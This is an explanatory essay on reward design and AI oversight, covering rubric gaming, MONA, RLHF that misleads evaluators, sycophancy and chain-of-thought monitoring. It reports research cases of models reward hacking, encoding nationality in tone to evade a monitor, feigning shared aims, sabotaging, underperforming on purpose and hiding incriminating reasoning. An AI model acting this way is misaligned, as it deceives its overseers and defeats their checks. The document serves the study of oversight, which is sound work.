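Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns the agent's next actions, from feedback, which concerns actions it has already taken. In its narrower senses, guidance steers exploration, for example by giving the agent a shortlist of actions to choose from.

If an expert shortlists two of the four moves at every step of the errand, the number of possible sequences falls from 4¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰. The expert can also use the shortlist to keep the robot out of the kitchen. But if the expert stops helping and the robot then discovers that the kitchen is quicker, it will learn to go that way with further practice. This is because limiting exploration only controls what an agent tries, and the reward still determines which of those attempts it learns to repeat.

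### Steering how a language model reasons

*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) separates these two effects in language models. Its method, Ctrl-R, makes a model try out chosen patterns of reasoning during training. The researchers, from the University of California, Los Angeles and Apple, identify each pattern by certain phrases. A solution counts as backtracking only if it contains "let me go back", "try another way" or one of two similar phrases.

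Ctrl-R changes the probability of each possible next word-piece x as follows:

guided probability of x ∝ π(x) × γ(x)

Here π(x) is the language model's own probability for x, and γ(x) estimates the chance that the solution will eventually contain one of the phrases if x comes next. γ comes from a simpler statistical model trained once to imitate the language model. Suppose the language model gives "Let" a probability of 1% and "So" 99%, and the chance of a suitable phrase is 50% after "Let" and 1% after "So". Guidance raises the probability of "Let" to about 34% and lowers that of "So" to about 66%. Once the phrase appears, the guidance stops and the language model continues by itself.

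Guided solutions are a biased sample of what the model would have written. To correct for this, the researchers give each solution a weight w, its probability under the model's own policy divided by its probability under guidance, and multiply the model's update from that solution by wᵝ. If w is 0.0001, the multiplier is 0.0001 when β is 1, about 0.16 when β is 0.2, and 1 when β is 0. The guidance affects only exploration when β is 1, but also fully shapes what the model learns when β is 0.

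The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 32.6% |
| Guidance affects only exploration (β = 1) | 32.5% |
| Guidance partly shapes learning (β = 0.2) | 33.9% |
| Guidance fully shapes learning (β = 0) | 31.8% |

When guidance affected only exploration, the trained model used the patterns about as often as an unguided model. When the correction was removed entirely, the model used them less often than an unguided model, because it had also learned from solutions in which the guidance had forced a phrase into gibberish.

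The intermediate setting also worked for a larger model with 8 billion parameters, raising its average from 54.9% to 56.3%. Rewarding the phrases directly, whenever the final answer was correct, raised it only to 55.3%. With that reward, the model said much more often that it was overthinking, but the answers where it said so did not meaningfully improve. The reward also had little effect on patterns that the model already rarely tried.

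These gains are small, and the researchers reported each method's best score from any point in training. The phrases are also only an indirect sign of how a model reasons, since a model can write "let me go back" without reconsidering anything. Ctrl-R is good evidence that developers can steer what a model explores, but much weaker evidence that they can choose how it reasons afterwards.

### Rearranging sub-policies after training

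Najar and Chetouani point out that an instruction such as "go to the lift" does the same job as a meta-controller's choice of option. If the robot has a sub-policy for each sub-task, a person can therefore redirect it by naming a different sub-task. Watkins and colleagues' simulated agents similarly followed a coach's directions as they moved.

Andreas and colleagues tested whether sub-policies still work in a new order. They kept two crafting tasks out of training, then ran the trained sub-policies in the order given by those tasks' sketches. This succeeded about three-quarters of the time without further learning, while a single network that received the whole sketch as input almost never succeeded. Both agents had the same information about step order, so the advantage came from building that order into the policy.

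The effect of replacing a sub-policy is harder to judge. Suppose the designers replace "ride up" with a sub-policy that uses the ramp, which ends at the far side of the building. The sub-policy for reaching the office has only started from the lift doors, so it may fail in an unfamiliar corridor, just as a cloned policy may fail after drifting off course. The designers would have to ensure that the new sub-policy finishes in a state that the next one can handle, or retrain both.

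### When detail gives the agent more to exploit

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the best-known case of an agent exploiting partial credit. The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing the race. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

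Potential-based shaping can stop an agent from gaining extra reward by going in circles, but a rubric for a language model comes with no such guarantee. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which Scale AI presented on its Scale Labs blog in September 2026, measured how badly training on rubrics can go wrong. The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. A cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers in training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to mark every training answer.

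At first, both judges' scores for the largest model's medical answers rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. A template like this can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" on any question.

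If the training judge always scored answers too high by the same amount, that would not explain why the stronger judge's score fell. But the stronger judge is also a language model, and the score could have fallen because its mistakes changed as the answers changed. The templates in the answers make this less likely, though grades from doctors and scientists would be better evidence.

### Making a rubric harder to game

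Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step. If mⱼ is 1 when criterion j stays in and 0 when it is left out, the reward becomes:

reward = (sum of mⱼwⱼcⱼ) / (sum of mⱼwⱼ)

As before, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies that criterion. Within a step, all 16 answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

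Leaving out criteria at random scales down an answer's average advantage over its group, which GRPO's standardisation then undoes, but it also changes how reliable that advantage is. Suppose one answer beats the group average by 0.5 on a single criterion and another beats it by 0.05 on each of ten, all with a weight of 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers have an average advantage of 0.25 before standardisation, but the standard deviation is 0.25 for the first and only 0.08 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a much less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

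The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the model with 8 billion parameters, in percent.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even with half of them missing, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. The peaks were nearly the same with and without this remedy, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have gotten most of the benefit. But finding that moment requires the expensive judge, while the remedy requires no extra judging. Each condition had only one run, and the benefits for smaller models were less consistent.

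The improvement was uneven across the medical criteria. With half the criteria missing, the model met 44.0% of the context-awareness criteria, up from 31.3%, while the share of communication criteria it met barely changed. An expert could not easily have predicted this difference from a rule that treats every criterion alike.

Leaving out criteria at random works less well when some are duplicates. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving them out together raises this to 50%, and it improved the scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers was worse than doing nothing, with a medical score of 27.0%, probably because it concentrated training on the criteria the model was already exploiting.

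The study did not compare long rubrics with short ones, so it does not show that adding criteria makes exploitation worse. StructRL provides more direct evidence, since dividing kitchen tasks into 52 rewarded sub-tasks led to a lower success rate than using no sub-tasks. But detail also helps people see which qualities have declined.

### Misbehaviour beyond the reward

Learning to exploit a reward can also change behaviour that nobody rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real training tasks where it could use them. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a programming agent.

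Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in them, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although it still learned to cheat. The effect of a reward therefore depended on the accompanying instructions as well as the behaviour it encouraged. The researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so the study shows that such misbehaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

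### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers usually respond to reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for a method that would work even if nobody could recognise the behaviour as bad. They focused on multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to obtain the undeserved reward.

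MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It replaces the later rewards in the agent's objective with an overseer's approval, so the agent learns to choose the action that maximises:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. The agent is trained to maximize only the immediate approval for each action. TAMER's agents also maximized only immediate feedback, but the aim there was to make learning easier.

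Suppose the office robot could earn its reward by picking up a loose brick at reception and later placing it on the desk's pressure sensor. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the robot credit for picking up the brick, because a reward follows. With MONA, picking it up earns nothing unless the overseer thinks a brick will help deliver the parcel, so the overseer doesn't have to foresee the trick. But if the robot already had the brick, MONA would not discourage placing it on the sensor, because that single move earns an immediate reward.

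Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert if the approval equals the return that an expert could expect after each action. In effect, the agent improves on the expert by one step of planning at a time.

### Three tests of MONA

The first test was a programming task for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. Gemini wrote ten test cases for a problem, and another language model judged whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests, with a small penalty for long programs. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards writing the tests.

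After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had kept back. These results held across ten runs of each method. However, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

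In the second test, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A rewarded decision scored 1 point and any other scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

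The ordinary agent scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more negative tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

The experiment shows that rewarding the outcome can produce a hidden code, but it does not show that monitoring causes one. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the ordinary agent still expressed nationality only through tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

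The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both and collect two rewards. With MONA, the approval came from a policy that did the task as intended. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents trained to plan many steps ahead learned to block the camera.

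This game also shows that MONA changes what the agent learns, not only what it explores. The researchers started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, so MONA could not help by keeping it from discovering that trick. The agent still unlearned the behaviour under MONA, in about as many steps as another agent took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so there was no stable coordination for MONA to prevent.

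### The price of short-sighted training

The approval has to come from judging the action itself, not its results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to automate the approval by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy's decision earned the reward. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Automatic step labels based on rollouts have the same weakness because they also reward a step for what follows it.

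Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the approval. In the most cautious, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only actions that would help them do so. This rules out plans the overseer could understand but not carry out, so the researchers generally prefer an overseer who judges how useful an action would be to the agent. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish and uses the actual result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

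MONA's main drawback is that it also discourages good plans that the overseer does not understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players, who only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The reward in Go is exactly right, so rejecting such moves would weaken play without any benefit. MONA makes more sense where the reward is unreliable and a plan that nobody understands could be either brilliant or harmful.

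A designer can reduce this drawback by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, longer planning made up for inaccurate approval, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without learning to block it. A designer who doesn't know what tricks are available to the agent can't tell how far ahead it can safely plan, and will have to guess cautiously.

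MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. An agent could also still stumble into the first half of a longer trick for some other reason. Because of MONA's drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for future ones whose plans people might be unable to judge. Their language-model tests had only two steps, so they are weak evidence of how it would work on a task with hundreds.

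The researchers could calculate perfect approval in Camera Dropbox. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval from a trained classifier. In Farquhar and colleagues' released results, an agent given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts, while one trained using MONA with perfect approval never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts.

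This result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

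## What experts can check once the learner outperforms them

Judgements can take a learner further than demonstrations can, because a judge only has to recognise success. But a judge rewards whatever looks like success. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human judgements to train a simulated hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera would have shown the failure, but on harder tasks it is often unclear what extra information would do the same.

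### Why checking may be easier than doing

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using learned rewards to train agents for tasks that people can't do themselves. They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, many scientists can competently review an outstanding research paper that they couldn't have written.

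They also draw an analogy with complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers to solve. Suppose the office robot has to find a round trip that passes through each of 20 rooms exactly once, in a building where only some rooms connect. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible orders, but anyone can check a proposed route by following its 20 moves. Most computer scientists believe no method can find such routes quickly in every building.

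The analogy is less encouraging when the robot reports that no such route exists, because nobody knows a quick way to check this in general. Many of the things people want to know about a capable agent's work are also negative claims, such as that a program has no security holes or that a summary leaves out nothing important. An expert can disprove such a claim with one counterexample, but can't confirm it just by failing to find one.

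Leike and colleagues point to yes-or-no questions as another exception. If an agent says only that a bridge will hold, an engineer has to redo the calculation to check the answer. They expect checking to become easier again if the agent also has to explain its answer, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

### Persuasive wrong answers

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

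For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on general chatbot preferences or on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model got a reward for each program that passed its two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

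They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning, and they earned more money for correct judgements. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

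| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With general preferences, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

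After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on their own tests. Some faulty programs passed all of these tests, though the model had never seen the tests. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

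The time limit probably explains some of the mistakes. An average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The experiment therefore shows how hurried judges perform, which is still relevant because people who compare chatbot answers for training often spend even less time on them.

### A fault in the experiment

Some of the result may come from how Wen and colleagues trained the models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the software had cut each passage to 482 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage. The model therefore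 had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and supplied the full passages. Training with general preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered a great deal. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

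This is a serious objection to the question-answering results. The programming result is less affected, although the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would judge the corrected model accurately. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and only doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

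In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o extremely sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when biased raters produce a reward that favours agreement over correctness. The formulas behind DPO show how much training can magnify such a bias. Suppose raters prefer a response that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it 60% of the time, and the starting model agrees 10% of the time. The best policy agrees 14% of the time if λ, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1, and 86% of the time if λ is 0.1. Developers can limit this by requiring the trained model to be no more sycophantic than the original, as the paper proposes,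 but someone must first notice the bias.

### Supervising the steps instead

If people can't trust their judgement of results, they could judge how the agent reached them. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argued for this approach, called process supervision, in which developers build systems from steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. Their argument is mainly about tasks where nobody can check the result in time, although process supervision can also improve accuracy in mathematics.

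An expert can judge today the reasoning behind a forecast of a policy's effects in 30 years, for example, even though nobody can wait that long to give a reward. Similarly, engineers trusted the plan for unfolding the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood the parts and how they fitted together, though they hadn't watched other telescopes unfold in the same way.

Their other argument is about safety. Designers usually reward a measure of success that doesn't fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. A sufficiently capable agent may find it easier to raise the measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. If people approve each step because they understand its purpose, the agent has less to gain from this kind of manipulation. MONA's use of an overseer's approval rests on a similar idea.

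Supervising steps means giving up some performance, because developers can nearly always improve a system's score by training all its parts together on the final result. The parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people understood. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge the pressure to train this way, and note that systems trained end to end replaced more structured ones in vision and language. They hope that a system could evaluate proposed changes to itself and reject any that would make its parts harder to understand. A reader of their essay replied that developers would have little reason to build in such a rule. Another reply suggested that people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome.

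### Dividing the work of checking

People can supervise the steps of a long task only if it can be divided into parts that make sense separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of reviewing the research on iron supplements. A system could search for studies, check whether each one is relevant, assess its risk of bias, and combine the results. People can demonstrate or judge each sub-task without doing the whole review.

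Leike and colleagues propose dividing the evaluation instead, which leaves the agent free to do the task in its own way. In recursive reward modelling, people first train an agent on tasks they can judge without help. That agent then helps them judge a more capable agent, which can help with the next one. To evaluate a novel, for instance, one assistant might summarise the plot and another might check the grammar or trace how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing the novel.

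The method only works if the parts cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel copies an existing book, training may favour copying. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether mistakes would build up from one generation of assistants to the next. If each generation were 95% as reliable as the one before, reliability would fall to about 60% of its original level after ten generations. But assistants that look for each other's mistakes might limit this build-up.

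Parts that look fine separately can also add up to a bad result. Suppose the review of iron supplements finds 20 studies, each with a debatable flaw, and half of them show a benefit. An agent could exclude the ten unfavourable studies and keep the others, giving a reasonable explanation each time. A person who checks the exclusions one by one might approve them all, even though the review would be badly misleading. Someone has to compare the decisions with each other to notice the pattern. Le and colleagues' inspections of sub-tasks can miss problems in a similar way, as the crushed parcel showed.

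Some tasks may not divide into useful sub-tasks. It is hard to say which smaller questions would have led experts to approve AlphaGo's 37th move, whose value depended on the whole board many moves later. This matters little in Go because the final score is reliable. In vision, people can often check the answer at a glance even if they can't explain how they recognise a cat. The worrying tasks are those that people can neither divide nor judge by the result, and it is hard to know in advance how common they are.

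### Critiques written by models

A model can also help by pointing out specific faults. If an agent writes a program and a critic names an input that makes it crash, a person only has to run the program on that input rather than search for the fault, which is usually the hard part. Leike and colleagues' complexity analogy also applies here, since the claim being checked is that the program works for every input, and the critic searches for a counterexample.

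*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that models can help to find bugs in other models' programs. But Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such help, including critiques, debates between models and automatically written test cases, hasn't tested it on subtle errors that mislead people. They name a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. A critic that quickly finds obvious bugs would save time, but might not help with the programs that fooled the students.

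Critic models also need training, and if people reward them for convincing objections, they may learn to invent faults. A person can easily expose an invented crash by running the program, but an expert could take days to rule out an invented flaw in a historical argument. Critiques are therefore most useful when a person can quickly check each objection. Even then, a critic's failure to find faults is weak evidence that the work is correct, because the critic may miss the same errors as the model that produced it.

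### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People or other models can read it for signs of misbehaviour. This is attractive because the task doesn't have to be specially divided, and a plan to cheat sometimes appears in the text.

According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, penalising a model for writing incriminating thoughts is risky because the model may learn to leave them out and keep misbehaving. OpenAI says its earlier work showed that this can happen.

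Suppose a model can solve a programming problem honestly in 30% of attempts, but can always pass the tests by cheating. Passing earns 1 point, and a grader takes the point away if the written reasoning admits to cheating. On average, honest work earns 0.3, open cheating earns 0 and silent cheating earns 1. Without the grader, open and silent cheating would both earn 1, so the model would have no incentive to hide its plan. The penalty still lets the model earn 1 by cheating but gives it a reason to hide the plan, which makes the written reasoning less useful as evidence.

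For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading written reasoning directly during reinforcement learning. But an automated check found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how easy these models were to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A technical error at Anthropic also exposed about 8% of the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

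Redwood Research, an outside group, called OpenAI's evidence moderately strong in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely but could miss a small, important one. For example, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, the grader would have scored 15 such attempts per million overall. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.) Penalising these attempts might have taught the model to stop mentioning that desire without changing its score on ordinary monitoring tests. Redwood Research considers such an outcome plausible but unlikely.

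Training can affect a model's reasoning even if graders never see it. Redwood's reviewer notes that rewarding a model's final outputs can also change how it reasons, and that a new model trained on an older model's text may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. These effects could matter more than accidentally grading the reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's earlier results were fairly reassuring. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and asking them follow-up questions helped further. Another OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, reported the finding stated in its title.

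OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

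Most of these evasion results come from tests in which the researchers asked for evasion, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard monitoring tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

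OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flags depend partly on what the model wrote about its intentions, and not only on what it did, some of the improvement could simply mean that Astra's reasoning reveals less.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more work without writing anything down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would take the idea further, until people could no longer read how models reason, though they didn't necessarily blame the design for Astra's lower monitorability. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it measures monitorability both during training and before deployment,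 which should at least reveal a decline on its tests before a model reaches the public.

OpenAI also concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning. One candidate is a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that could detect planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the faulty programs from their own model. Training a model to insert a flaw on cue may create an internal signal that a probe can find, and this signal may be missing in a model that has merely learned to pass simple tests. Success on planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a probe would catch unintended mistakes.
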